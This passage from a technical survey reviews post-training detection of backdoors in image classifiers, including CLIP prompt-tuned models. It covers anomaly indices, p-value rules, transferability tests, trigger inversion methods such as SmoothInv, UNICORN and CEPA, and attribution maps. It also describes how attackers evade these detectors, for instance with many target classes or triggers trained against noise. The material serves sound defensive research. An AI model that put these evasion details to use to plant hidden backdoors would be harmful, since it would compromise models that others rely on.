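Using several statistics adds more tests, and so more chances of a false alarm. In *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for a common change that a trigger makes to a network's internal activations. They score its size and consistency at two layers, which gives four indices, and suggest flagging a network if any index reaches 2. Their clean CIFAR-10 network scored 0.50, 0.23, 0.75 and 2.02, so this rule would flag it. Four independent statistics on ten classes would make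 40 tests and give a false alarm rate of 60%. The real rate should be lower because the statistics come from the same network and overlap. Raising the threshold to 3 would lower the calculated rate to about 5%. It would still have flagged all four backdoored networks in this experiment, since each had at least one index above 7.

### Too few classes or too many targets

The index compares each class with a majority of ordinary classes, which a two-class network cannot provide. If the mask sizes are $a$ and $b$, the median is halfway between them, and the MAD is the distance from either one to the median. Each class therefore has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whether the masks are 10 and 500 or 99 and 100. Qiu and colleagues proved this and concluded that Neural Cleanse would classify every two-class model as clean. Such models are common, for instance in medical diagnosis.

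With three classes, the index varies but means little. The median is the middle score, and the MAD is the smaller of the gaps between it and the other two scores. If the mask sizes are 90, 100 and 102, the smallest mask gets an index of 3.4 because the other two are close together. If they are 10, 100 and 150, the smallest gets only 1.2, although it is a tenth the size of the next one.

Many target classes cause the same problem in a bigger network. If four of the ten classes in the earlier example are targets, the mask sizes might be 40, 42, 44, 46, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110. The median is still 99, and the smallest mask has an index of 4.2. If a fifth class is also a target and its mask shrinks from 98 to 48, the median drops to 74 and the smallest mask's index drops to 0.75. If all ten classes are targets, all the masks are small and none stands out.

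The index fails earlier on real scores, which are less regular. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it stopped working reliably on traffic signs once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. It could handle up to 3 target classes out of 10 for digits, and up to 24 out of 65 and 375 out of 1,283 in two face recognition tasks. Only the comparison between classes failed, since the search still reconstructed the right trigger for every target class, and those masks were all smaller than the masks of the other classes. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, retraining the network against all the recovered triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

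Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are not targets, since an attacker who plants many backdoors risks discovery. Their own results weaken this argument, because the index was less likely to reveal backdoors when there were more targets, and three of their four kinds of network could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images. The digit-plus-one attack in *BadNets* also makes every class a target.

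### Other outlier tests

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the threshold of 2 but computes the MAD only from the scores below the median, since a long upper tail is no evidence of how small an ordinary trigger can be. This makes no difference for the ten masks above. The deviations below the median are 1, 4, 6, 9 and 59, and their median is again 6.

Chen and colleagues' method worked on the networks they tested, but its nominal significance level of 5% does not describe its false alarm rate. They present the decision as a hypothesis test that assumes normal scores. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but only 2.3% lie that far below it, and they flag only low scores. The level also applies to one class at a time, while their networks had up to 2,622 classes. If scores were independent and normal, almost every clean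 network of that size would have a class beyond the threshold. None of their clean networks did, which again suggests that the lower tail is shorter than a normal distribution's.

Dixon's Q-test, an old test for stray values in small sets of measurements, uses neither the median nor the MAD. It divides the gap between the smallest score and its neighbour by the range of all the scores:

$$Q=\frac{x_{(2)}-x_{(1)}}{x_{(K)}-x_{(1)}}$$

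where $x_{(1)}$ is the smallest score, $x_{(2)}$ the next and $x_{(K)}$ the largest. The original masks give $Q = 50/70 = 0.71$. For ten normal scores, the smallest one produces a $Q$ above about 0.41 only 5% of the time, so the test flags the class. With 78 in place of 40, $Q = 12/32 = 0.38$, and the network passes, although its anomaly index was 2.4. The critical value already allows for the fact that the tester picked out the smallest of ten scores.

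However, the test fails when there is a second target class. If the two smallest masks are 40 and 42, the gap shrinks to 2 and $Q$ to 0.03, while the anomaly index still flags both classes with values above 6. Dixon's test is also useless for a classifier with only two classes, because the gap is then the whole range and $Q$ always equals 1.

### P-values from the most extreme score

The 2019 method by Xiang and colleagues accounts for the number of tests in its decision. For each of the $K(K-1)$ pairs of source and target classes, they look for a small change that moves 80% of the source images to the target class when added to their pixels. They then use the sizes of these changes to reach a verdict in four steps.

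1. Take the reciprocal of each size, $r = 1/\text{size}$, so that an unusually small change has a large score.
2. Set aside the $K-1$ largest scores, because a single target class can account for that many.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the remaining scores. Let $G(r)$ be the fitted probability that an innocent pair scores below $r$.
4. Compute the probability that the largest of $K(K-1)$ innocent scores would be at least as large as the largest one observed, $r_{\max}$:

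$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

The method flags the network if $p$ is below 0.05. Suppose that only 1 innocent pair in 1,000 would reach $r_{\max}$. A ten-class network has 90 pairs, so $p$ is 0.086 and the method does not flag the network. If only 1 in 10,000 would reach it, $p$ is 0.009 and the method flags the network.

If the fit in the third step includes a backdoor's scores, they stretch the curve and no longer stand out. When Xiang and colleagues included these scores for three groups of 25 backdoored networks, the detection rates fell from 92%, 92% and 100% to 48%, 44% and 52%. The searches were the same, so the whole loss came from the decision rule. But leaving out the largest scores makes the curve too narrow when the network is clean. They therefore treat the remaining scores as only the part of the curve below a cut-off, fit the curve on that basis, and then extend it above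 the cut-off. The method flagged none of the 25 clean networks at the 0.05 threshold.

*L-RED* (2020) applies the same idea to one score per class, leaving only the largest score out of the fit and using the power $K$. A narrow curve can produce a very small $p$. With the smallest of the ten masks at 78, a plain Gamma fit to the other nine reciprocals gives a $p$ below 0.001, which suggests much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an index of 2.4 or a failed Q-test does. Nine scores are also very few for estimating the tail of a distribution.

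*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead computes a p-value for each candidate target class, using a curve fitted to the scores of all the other classes. It then corrects the smallest of them, $p_{\min}$, for having been the smallest of $K$:

$$p = 1-(1-p_{\min})^K$$

With ten classes, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01 becomes 0.096. All three rules correctly account for the number of tests, but they need scores from non-target classes as a baseline, so they don't work on a two-class network or one where every class is a target.

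### Judging each class on its own

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, test whether a change that fools the network on one image also fools it on others, instead of comparing classes. The smallest change that moves an image to another class is usually specific to that image in a clean network, but in a backdoored network it may resemble the trigger, which works on nearly all images.

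To test one candidate target class in a two-class network, the defender uses about 20 clean images from the other class. The defender finds a minimal change that makes the network misclassify one image, applies it to all the others and records which of them the network also misclassifies. Since one image can have several near-minimal changes, the defender repeats the search from random starting points until four rounds in a row add no new images to the record. The defender does this for each image in turn. The expected transferability (ET) is the share of other images recorded, averaged over all the images. If ET exceeds 1/2, the defender concludes that the candidate is a target class.

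The threshold comes from considering two random images of the same class. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer works in one direction only, and each direction is equally likely. Therefore

$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{both}} + \tfrac12\,(1-P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}})$$

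If 10% of pairs transfer both ways and 70% not at all, ET is 0.2. If a backdoor changes these figures to 80% and 5%, ET rises to 0.875. The formula is exact, but 1/2 is a good threshold only if most pairs in a clean network don't transfer at all. Xiang and colleagues support this with earlier work on adversarial examples and a check of 50 image pairs on each of six clean networks. For most pairs, a change that fooled the network on both images had to be larger than either image's own minimal change. This is good evidence about ordinary networks, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular one behaves this way.

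The method did well on two-class networks made from six image collections. In 170 of the backdoored networks both classes were targets, which no method that compares classes could detect, and the method identified both targets in 163. When the search added a change to the pixels, none of 145 clean networks exceeded 1/2 and caused a false alarm, but 14 did when the search used a mask and pattern as in Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues recommend running both searches when the type of trigger is unknown, which would have given a false alarm rate of about 10% on these networks.

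When there are more than two classes, the defender pools the images of all classes except the candidate. In nine backdoored networks with one to three target classes each, the highest ET was between 0.65 and 0.99, while in three clean networks it was at most 0.27. Pooling suits a trigger that works on every class. If a trigger works on only one source class, most pairs in the pool will not transfer, and the defender would have to test the source classes separately. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, even with a fixed threshold.

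### Thresholds from reference models

A defender who has clean networks for the same task can measure their scores instead of assuming a distribution. If 5% of these networks have a smallest mask below 30, then a threshold of 30 has a false alarm rate of about 5%, regardless of the distribution's shape or the number of classes. This works even with two classes, because it compares networks rather than classes.

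The reference networks must match the suspect one closely. In 2022, Xiang and colleagues compared mask sizes across their two-class networks. Target classes were generally separable from the rest within one image collection and network design, but no single threshold worked across collections, because masks for 96-by-96-pixel images were commonly larger than masks for 32-by-32 ones. A fixed limit on trigger size, such as K-Arm's, must therefore be reset for each kind of image.

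Xiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to obtain suitable reference networks. Someone who can train many clean networks for a task has little need to download one from a stranger. The objection is weaker for a repository or an auditor that checks hundreds of similar models, because it can spread the work of training reference networks across them.

Other detectors learn the whole decision from examples. MNTD trains a classifier on clean and backdoored networks, then applies it to new ones. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD had a good AUC but could not reliably judge a single model. Both can be true because judging one model requires a threshold, while AUC is calculated without choosing one, and a threshold that suits the training networks may not suit that model.

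## Searching for triggers that are not patches

A detector's decision rule can only compare the triggers that its search produces. Most detectors use a mask-and-pattern search, which looks for fixed colours in a small part of the image. Many triggers do not have that form. Blended triggers cover the whole image, and warping triggers change the colours of each image differently, so no fixed pattern can reproduce a warp.

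Later methods replace the small mask with some other restriction on the search. They need one because a search that could turn any photograph into a picture of a cat would find a "trigger" for the cat class in every network. Each method's strengths and failures mostly follow from the restriction it uses.

### Adversarial images for a smoothed classifier

The simplest approach is to let gradient descent alter any pixel, as long as the total change stays below a limit. On an ordinary network, this mostly produces a faint speckle that fools the network on one image and reveals little about a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, got much more readable images by attacking a smoothed copy of the network.

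A smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times and averages the outputs:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x+\delta_i)$$

where $F$ gives the network's probability for each class and each $\delta_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of $G$ is the average of the gradients at the $N$ noisy copies.

To see why this helps, suppose that the output for one class depends on a single pixel. The output stays flat until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then climbs by 1 between 0.5 and 0.6, except that it also has a ripple with a height of 0.01 that repeats every 0.01. At a pixel value of 0.3, the gradient comes only from the ripple, whose slope can be as large as 6.3 in either direction. If we average the gradient over enough copies with noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ added, the ripple's positive and negative slopes cancel. About 9% of the copies land on the climb,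 where the slope is 10, so the average slope is about 0.9 and points towards the climb.

Ordinary adversarial perturbations exploit small local fluctuations in the class score, while a planted trigger tends to produce a broader, steadier increase. Noise can also activate some neurons that are inactive on the clean image and would otherwise contribute zero gradient. But smoothing helps only if the trigger still works under the noise.

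Sun and colleagues' procedure has four steps.

1. Put a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, in front of the suspect classifier, which would otherwise misclassify many noisy images. Smooth the two together.
2. Use projected gradient descent to push some test images away from their true class. The limit applies to the $\ell_2$ norm of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and is much larger than for ordinary adversarial examples.
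3. Look through the results for dense spots of colour that don't belong in the picture.
4. Make a 30-by-30 patch from such a spot, by cropping it or by filling a square with its colour, and try the patch on other images.

They tried this on ImageNet classifiers with two and five classes, backdoored by three attacks. The new patches had attack success rates between 68% and almost 100%, and in all six classifiers they worked better than the planted trigger. In one five-class network, the best new patch succeeded 89% of the time and the planted trigger 73%. Choosing the best of several patches inflates the first figure, but random crops from the same adversarial images reached at most about 20%.

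A person has to do the third step, and the researchers already knew what to look for, so Sun and colleagues asked 15 people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors to judge 50 TrojAI classifiers. Five people saw adversarial images of the smoothed networks and were right 89% of the time. Another five saw adversarial images of the original networks and were right 68% of the time. The last five saw only attribution maps of clean images and were right 52% of the time. Patches made by the first group changed the predicted class of 97% of images for backdoored classifiers and 6% for clean ones. This difference is the most useful result for detection, because clean networks also have patches that work on many images, but the participants rarely found them.

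Sun and colleagues consider the human judge an advantage, since an attacker could design a trigger to fool an automatic one. But a human judge also makes the outcome depend on who is judging. When they backdoored a panda classifier with a black-and-white trigger, no suspicious colours appeared. They still built patches that outperformed the original trigger (83% and 89%, compared with 76%), but they had to raise the limit on how much the image could change and crop noisy regions that a beginner might have missed.

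### Recovering a trigger from one image

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, removed the human judge. Their method, SmoothInv, starts from a single clean image $x$ and looks for the change $p$ that solves

$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log G_t(x+p)$$

where $G_t$ is the smoothed classifier's probability for a candidate class $t$. It takes 400 steps of projected gradient descent and has no mask or penalty to balance. The defender then adds $p$ to other clean images. If it moves most of them to class $t$ as well, $t$ is probably the target class. Xiang and colleagues' test of expected transferability relies on the same difference between a planted trigger and a change that suits only one image.

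Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored classifiers. The table shows how often triggers recovered from one image worked on others, averaged over ten starting images, when the search was given the right target class.

| Trigger used | TrojAI polygon | 30-by-30 square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own | 100% | 54% | 99% | 80% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
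| Tao and colleagues' search | 11% | 24% | 31% | 43% |
| Same search without smoothing | 36% | 54% | 84% | 85% |
| SmoothInv, no denoiser | 88% | 88% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

SmoothInv's results use the best of eight combinations of noise level and size limit for each image, so they are somewhat optimistic. Smoothing helped most with the two bigger triggers. An unsmoothed search with the same size limit did quite well on the tiny ones, which suggests that much of the improvement over Neural Cleanse on those triggers came from dropping the mask.

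The two papers report conflicting results on whether a denoiser helps. In the 2020 experiments, smoothing without a denoiser produced no visible pattern, but SmoothInv worked better without one on all four classifiers. Sun and Kolter explain that the denoiser can weaken the trigger along with the noise, and that the smoothed network only has to recognise triggered images, not ordinary ones. The 2020 experiments also used the highest of SmoothInv's four noise levels throughout and did not target a particular class, so these settings may account for part of the difference.

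An attacker can exploit the denoiser. Sun and Kolter used a 10-by-10 patch of Gaussian noise as the trigger, and it failed completely on a smoothed classifier with a denoiser, even at the lowest noise level. Without the denoiser, SmoothInv still recovered triggers that worked 65% of the time, or 91% with a larger size limit. They also trained a network to respond to the nine-pixel trigger, but not when noise was added. This reduced the trigger's success rate on the smoothed copy from 95% to 60%, but the recovered triggers still worked 89% of the time.

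SmoothInv found the right target class in all four networks, but Sun and Kolter leave using it to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones to future work. Both methods are also largely limited to patch-like triggers. Sun and Kolter report that SmoothInv does not work on warping or filter triggers, probably because a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm suits concentrated changes. Shifting an image by one pixel can change a great many pixel values while hardly affecting its appearance.

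### FeatureRE's hyperplane

A warp changes different pixel values in every picture, but the network still has to recognise it, so triggered images should share some feature at a layer between the pixels and the output. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues search for this shared feature with a method called FeatureRE.

FeatureRE splits the network at an internal layer. Let $a$ be the list of activations at that layer for one image. A feature mask $m$ and a feature pattern $t$ define the set

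$$H = \{a \mid m\odot a = m\odot t\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose there are four activations, with $m = (1,0,0,1)$ and $t = (5,0,0,2)$. Then $H$ contains every list whose first entry is 5 and whose last is 2, whatever the two in the middle are. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. The selected activations identify the trigger, and the others remain free to describe the rest of the picture.

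This is the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse moved from pixels to features. A search for $m$ and $t$ alone could end at activations that no real image produces, however, so FeatureRE also optimises a function $F$ that alters the image itself. For each candidate class it adjusts $F$ and then the feature mask, under two conditions on the features:

- The activations of the altered images must lie close to $H$ with high probability. They need not match it exactly, because real activations vary from image to image.
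- The feature mask must stay below a fixed size. If it covered every feature, all altered images would need identical activations, and nothing of the original picture would remain.

The result is an image transformation and a set of features. The transformation can be a warp or a change of lighting, as long as it has a consistent effect inside the network.

### UNICORN's learned transformation

Largely the same group went back to the input. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, observe that a trigger may be a simple mask and pattern once the image is written in other terms. They convert the image with a function $P$, apply the mask and pattern there, and convert the result back with $Q$:

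$$\tilde{x} = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

If $P$ and $Q$ change nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. The defender generally doesn't know which conversion suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN uses a neural network for each function and trains both during the search. It minimises the loss for the candidate class subject to four constraints.

- Converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image.
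- The mask $m$ may cover at most 10% of the converted image.
- The triggered image must look like the original. The measure is structural similarity (SSIM), a score for how alike two pictures appear that equals 1 for identical ones, and it must exceed 0.85.
- The trigger must override the rest of the image inside the network. UNICORN selects up to 10% of the features at the last convolutional layer, takes their activations from a triggered image and fills in the others from a different clean image. The remaining layers must still output the candidate class.

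Each constraint has its own term in the loss. The term gets a large weight while the search violates the constraint and a weight of zero once the search satisfies it.

The fourth constraint separates a planted trigger from a transformation that happens to fool the network. To test this, Wang, Mei and colleagues took a network with a known patch trigger and replaced the activations not tied to the trigger with those of 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95% of the time. Across eight attacks on one network design, recovered triggers worked on about 94% of test images with the constraint and 65% without it.

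The eight attacks included a patch, a blended image, three photo filters and a warp. Using ten clean images per class, UNICORN recovered triggers with an average attack success rate of 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Finding a trigger that works does not by itself establish that a network has a backdoor, so the separate detection experiment is more informative. It used only ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and UNICORN flagged a network if the trigger recovered for any class had a success rate above 90%.

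| | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch models found | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Filter models found | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Warp models found | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Clean models flagged | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The gains on filters and warps are too large to be luck, but the false alarm rate is much less certain. Wang, Mei and colleagues write that they trained 20 clean models for each attack, but each method's number of false alarms is the same in all three comparisons, so they probably used the same 20 models each time.

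UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Li and colleagues point out that the computation grows quickly if a trigger works on only one source class, since the search may then need a pair of conversion networks for each of the 90 class pairs in a ten-class network. They also object that the defender may need clean training data to prepare these networks. This objection seems less serious, because UNICORN trains the networks during the search, on the few clean images the search already uses.

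### A common shift in the activations

Li and colleagues' own method, CEPA, needs no conversion networks and makes no assumption about how the attacker altered the image. Every clean image $x$ gets its own change $\delta_x$, and the only thing the changes must share is their effect on an internal layer. For a candidate class $t$, CEPA minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\lVert f(x+\delta_x)-f(x)-\mu\rVert^2\Big)$$

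where $D$ is the set of clean images from the other classes, $p_t$ is the network's probability for class $t$, and $f$ gives the activations at the chosen layer. The vector $\mu$ is the common shift. The first term moves each image to class $t$, and the second penalises changes whose internal effect differs from $\mu$.

The search alternates between adjusting every $\delta_x$ by gradient descent and setting $\mu$ to the average of the shifts $f(x+\delta_x)-f(x)$, which is the best value while the changes $\delta_x$ stay fixed. All changes start at zero, and there is no explicit penalty on their size. The search stops once they no longer shrink while more than 90% of the images reach class $t$. CEPA raises $\lambda$ to enforce more agreement if the success rate stays above 90%, and lowers $\lambda$ if the rate stays below 90%.

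CEPA can move images to any class this way. It identifies the target class by the resulting shifts, which should have an unusually large average $\mu$ and be unusually similar to one another. The ratio $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ measures how much the shifts differ, where $\sigma$ is their typical distance from $\mu$.

For the target class, the shifts of three images in a layer with two activations might be (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1). Their average is (5, 0), which has length 5, and $\sigma$ is 0.82, so the ratio is 0.16. For an innocent class, the shifts might be (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0), each exploiting something different to move its image. Their average is (0, 1), which has length 1, and $\sigma$ is 2.8, so the ratio is also 2.8.

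Li and colleagues expect a large shift because the trigger has to outweigh every feature of the true class in the image. The anomaly index then compares each measure across the classes.

Li and colleagues tested a patch, a blended picture, a warp and a faint chessboard that changes every pixel by 2/255. At the fifth layer of a ResNet-18, the target class's index, based on the length of $\mu$, was 27 for the patch and just over 7 for each of the others. At the thirteenth layer, the chessboard was no longer detectable, with indices of 0.2 and 0.3. In another network, trained on CIFAR-100, a patch had an index of 28 at the fifth layer and 0.5 at the tenth. Because the choice of layer can determine the result, Li and colleagues recommend scanning several.

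The method can also convert the shift back into a trigger. For an unseen image, it searches for the change that moves the activations by $\mu$. On CIFAR-10, these changes worked on 81% of images for the warp attack and on 89% to 93% for the other three. In the patch experiment, the recovered change looked different from the patch but was in the same place.

The evidence is thin for a method meant to be universal. The CIFAR-10 tests used one network per attack, always with class 9 as the target, and one clean network. The CIFAR-100 tests used one network with a patch backdoor and one clean network, which CEPA did not flag. Li and colleagues also trained a network in which the trigger's shifts differed from each other as much as possible. They had to poison half the training data to get an attack success rate of even 75%, and CEPA found the backdoor with an index of 46. However, the attack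 made the shifts differ in the second-to-last layer and CEPA looked at the fifth, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the layer CEPA uses.

CEPA is slow as well. Scanning the CIFAR-10 network took about two hours, compared with 20 minutes to train it, and scanning the CIFAR-100 network took about 40 hours.

### Noise on the neurons

Unlike these methods, which start from an altered image, BAN, a detector from 2024, alters the network. It computes the gradient of the loss on clean images with respect to the weights and follows it uphill to find the small change to the neurons that raises the loss most. In a backdoored network, this change often activates the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network assigns many clean images to the target class. In a clean network, the errors should be spread across more classes.

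BAN combines this noise with a mask over internal features, similar in purpose to FeatureRE's. The defender doesn't have to guess how the trigger changes the pixels. But a large enough disturbance will make any classifier fail, and one class may collect most of the errors even without a backdoor, so BAN has to limit the noise just as the other methods limit changes to the image.

### Classifiers built from CLIP

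*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies trigger inversion to a newer kind of classifier, built on CLIP. CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an image and a text into lists of numbers of the same length. To classify an image, it compares the image's list with the list for each class name and picks the closest. Users often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small extra network that uses the image to adjust the text that goes with the class names.

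An attacker who does the tuning can hide the backdoor in the extra network. The trigger then barely changes the image's list but changes the text lists so that the target class's list is the closest to the image's. A detector that looks for unusual image features could easily miss this backdoor.

CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint change $\delta$ that works on every image. For a candidate class $c$, it maximises the average margin

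$$l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}\, l_{c'}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255$$

where $l_c$ measures how well the image matches class $c$. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so $\delta$ may cover the whole picture but cannot be strong anywhere. The search makes a single pass of 32 steps through about 1,000 unlabelled images. These are out-of-distribution, meaning that they show none of the classes in question, so the defender needs no data for the classifier's own task. The method then tests $\delta$ on further images of this kind and scores each class by

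$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

where each $z$ is the distance from the mean over all classes in standard deviations. A target class should have a high attack success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector standardises $S$ once more and flags the model if any class reaches 2.

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets, 50 in all. The four attacks used different triggers: a faint one designed for prompt tuning (BadCLIP), a blended one, a warp, and one that was both sparse and faint. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly: 9 of the 10 clean models and 38 of the 40 backdoored ones. (The paper's conclusion gives 94% as the share of backdoored models detected, but that is the share of all models classified correctly.) Of the 38 backdoored models it detected, it identified the right target class in 37 and flagged the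 other because of a wrong class. Its AUC was 0.973, against 0.687 for an adapted version of Tao and colleagues' search and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which did no better than guessing.

The figures for Caltech101, a set of object photographs, show where the score comes from. The last column is calculated from the differences that Jindal and colleagues report.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger, target class | Recovered trigger, best other class |
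|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.0% | 26.3% |
| Warp | 95.7% | 73.3% | 22.7% |

For the clean model, the target class is the one that the attacks used. The blended trigger's strength is 40/255 or more, at least ten times the search's limit, but CLIP-Inspector still found a faint substitute that worked almost as well. The warp was harder to imitate by adding a fixed change, and two of the three target classes that the method failed to identify were in warped models. Even so, the 73% success rate for the warp is far above the rate for any innocent class. In the clean model, the most susceptible class reached 34%, more than any innocent class in either backdoored model. A fixed threshold on the success rate would have to be above 34%.

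All the errors came from three datasets (aircraft models, textures and satellite images) on which the clean classifier was only 32% to 50% accurate for classes outside its tuning data. If a network easily confuses its classes, a faint change can move images between them without any backdoor. Jindal and colleagues argue that nobody would bother to backdoor such a poor classifier.

The test also made the search a little easier than it would be in practice. Each scan covered at most 50 candidate classes, and Jindal and colleagues made sure the true target was among them. Their limit of 4/255 was also the same as the BadCLIP attacker's.

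The number of images used to recover a trigger matters more than whether they come from the classifier's own task. On BadCLIP models, recovered triggers worked 95% of the time with 1,000 out-of-distribution images and 60% with 100, compared with 99% with images from the classifier's own task.

Jindal and colleagues also made the backdoor harder to approximate by training the network to ignore noisy versions of the BadCLIP trigger. The attacker's success rate fell from 99% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector still found 8 of the 10 backdoors.

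### The cost of a freer search

If a search can use every change that a narrower one can, and some others besides, the smallest trigger it finds can only be the same size or smaller. Write $A$ for the narrower set of allowed changes and $B$ for the wider one. Then for every class $c$,

$$\min_{T\in B_c}\text{size}(T)\;\le\;\min_{T\in A_c}\text{size}(T)$$

where $A_c$ and $B_c$ contain the changes that move nearly all images to $c$. As with Tao and colleagues' search, this helps detection only if the target's trigger shrinks more than the others, as it should when the attacker used a warp and the narrower search allowed only patches. For an ordinary patch, the wider search may shrink only the others.

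A working trigger is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless its size is limited. For the same class of the clean Caltech101 model, Neural Cleanse found a trigger with a 99.6% success rate, while CLIP-Inspector reached only 7.5%. Neural Cleanse shrinks its mask as far as it can while the trigger still works and then uses the mask's size to detect a backdoor, whereas CLIP-Inspector fixes the size and uses the success rate. Both approaches are reasonable, but a method that neither limited nor measured the trigger's size would find a working trigger for every class of every network.

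UNICORN recovered triggers best with an intermediate limit on how much of the converted image its mask may cover. Wang, Mei and colleagues varied this limit and compared the internal activations from the recovered trigger with those from the real one. For a patch, the similarity was 0.46 at a limit of 1%, 0.88 at 10% and 0.80 at 20%. For a photo filter, the values at the same limits were 0.38, 0.72 and 0.59. The search could not express the trigger when the limit was too tight, and found something else that worked when it was too loose. When they removed the requirement that the triggered image resemble the original, it became difficult to tell what the pictures showed.

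The published false alarm rates barely show this drawback. UNICORN and Neural Cleanse each flagged one of 20 clean models, while TABOR, which is also limited to patches, like Neural Cleanse, flagged three. With so few clean models, a test could easily miss a rise from 5% to 15%. On patch triggers, where the extra freedom isn't needed, K-Arm made no errors on 40 models and UNICORN made two.

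## Using attribution maps to locate a trigger

The searches described so far all have to construct a change to the image, which can take hours for a network with many classes. An attribution map is much cheaper. It leaves the image alone and gives every pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. If a sticker makes a network read a stop sign as a speed limit, the sticker should score far higher than the rest of the sign. (Attribution can also mean tracing an output back to training images, but that technique compares gradients with respect to the weights.)

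### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the plain input gradient, the slope of one class's output for each pixel:

$$M_y(x)=\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the output for class $y$ before the softmax, the final step that turns outputs into probabilities. A class's probability can rise just because another class's output fell, so a map based on probabilities would mix this effect with changes in the class's own output.

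Suppose the target class's output depends on a trigger pixel $a$ and an ordinary pixel $b$, both between 0 and 1:

$$f(a,b)=3\min(a,\,0.5)+b$$

The output rises quickly with the trigger pixel's value $a$ until $a$ reaches 0.5, then stays flat as $a$ increases further. In a triggered image with $a=1$ and the ordinary pixel at $b=0.4$, the output is 1.9, and 1.5 of that comes from the trigger pixel. But the slope there is 0 for the trigger pixel and 1 for the ordinary pixel, so the plain gradient highlights the wrong pixel. The gradient measures the effect of a small further change in a pixel, which may differ from the pixel's contribution to the current output.

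Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_y\big(x'+s(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

With a black baseline, the trigger pixel's slope is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1.5, and multiplying it by the pixel's change of 1 gives a score of 1.5. The ordinary pixel scores $1\times0.4=0.4$. With this method, the scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images, which is 1.9 here. The choice of baseline matters because a black trigger pixel would score zero against a black baseline, since $x_i-x'_i$ is zero.

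Grad-CAM works with the activations of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which shows where in the image one feature appears. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over each grid $A^k$ to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_y=\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

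where $Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. Take two 2-by-2 grids, one for the trigger's pattern and one for fur, and suppose that their weights for the target class are 0.5 and −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.25\\-0.25&2\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The map correctly points to the bottom right corner. But in a 32 by 32 pixel image, each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map cannot outline a small patch.

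### Judging a model from clean images

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) used plain gradients to decide whether a model has a backdoor, without any triggered images. This would work in the two-pixel example, where the trigger pixel's slope on a clean image with $a=0.1$ is 3, the highest in the image. The method would fail if the trigger worked only through neurons that are inactive on clean images, so only experiments can show whether clean images are enough.

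The method has three steps.

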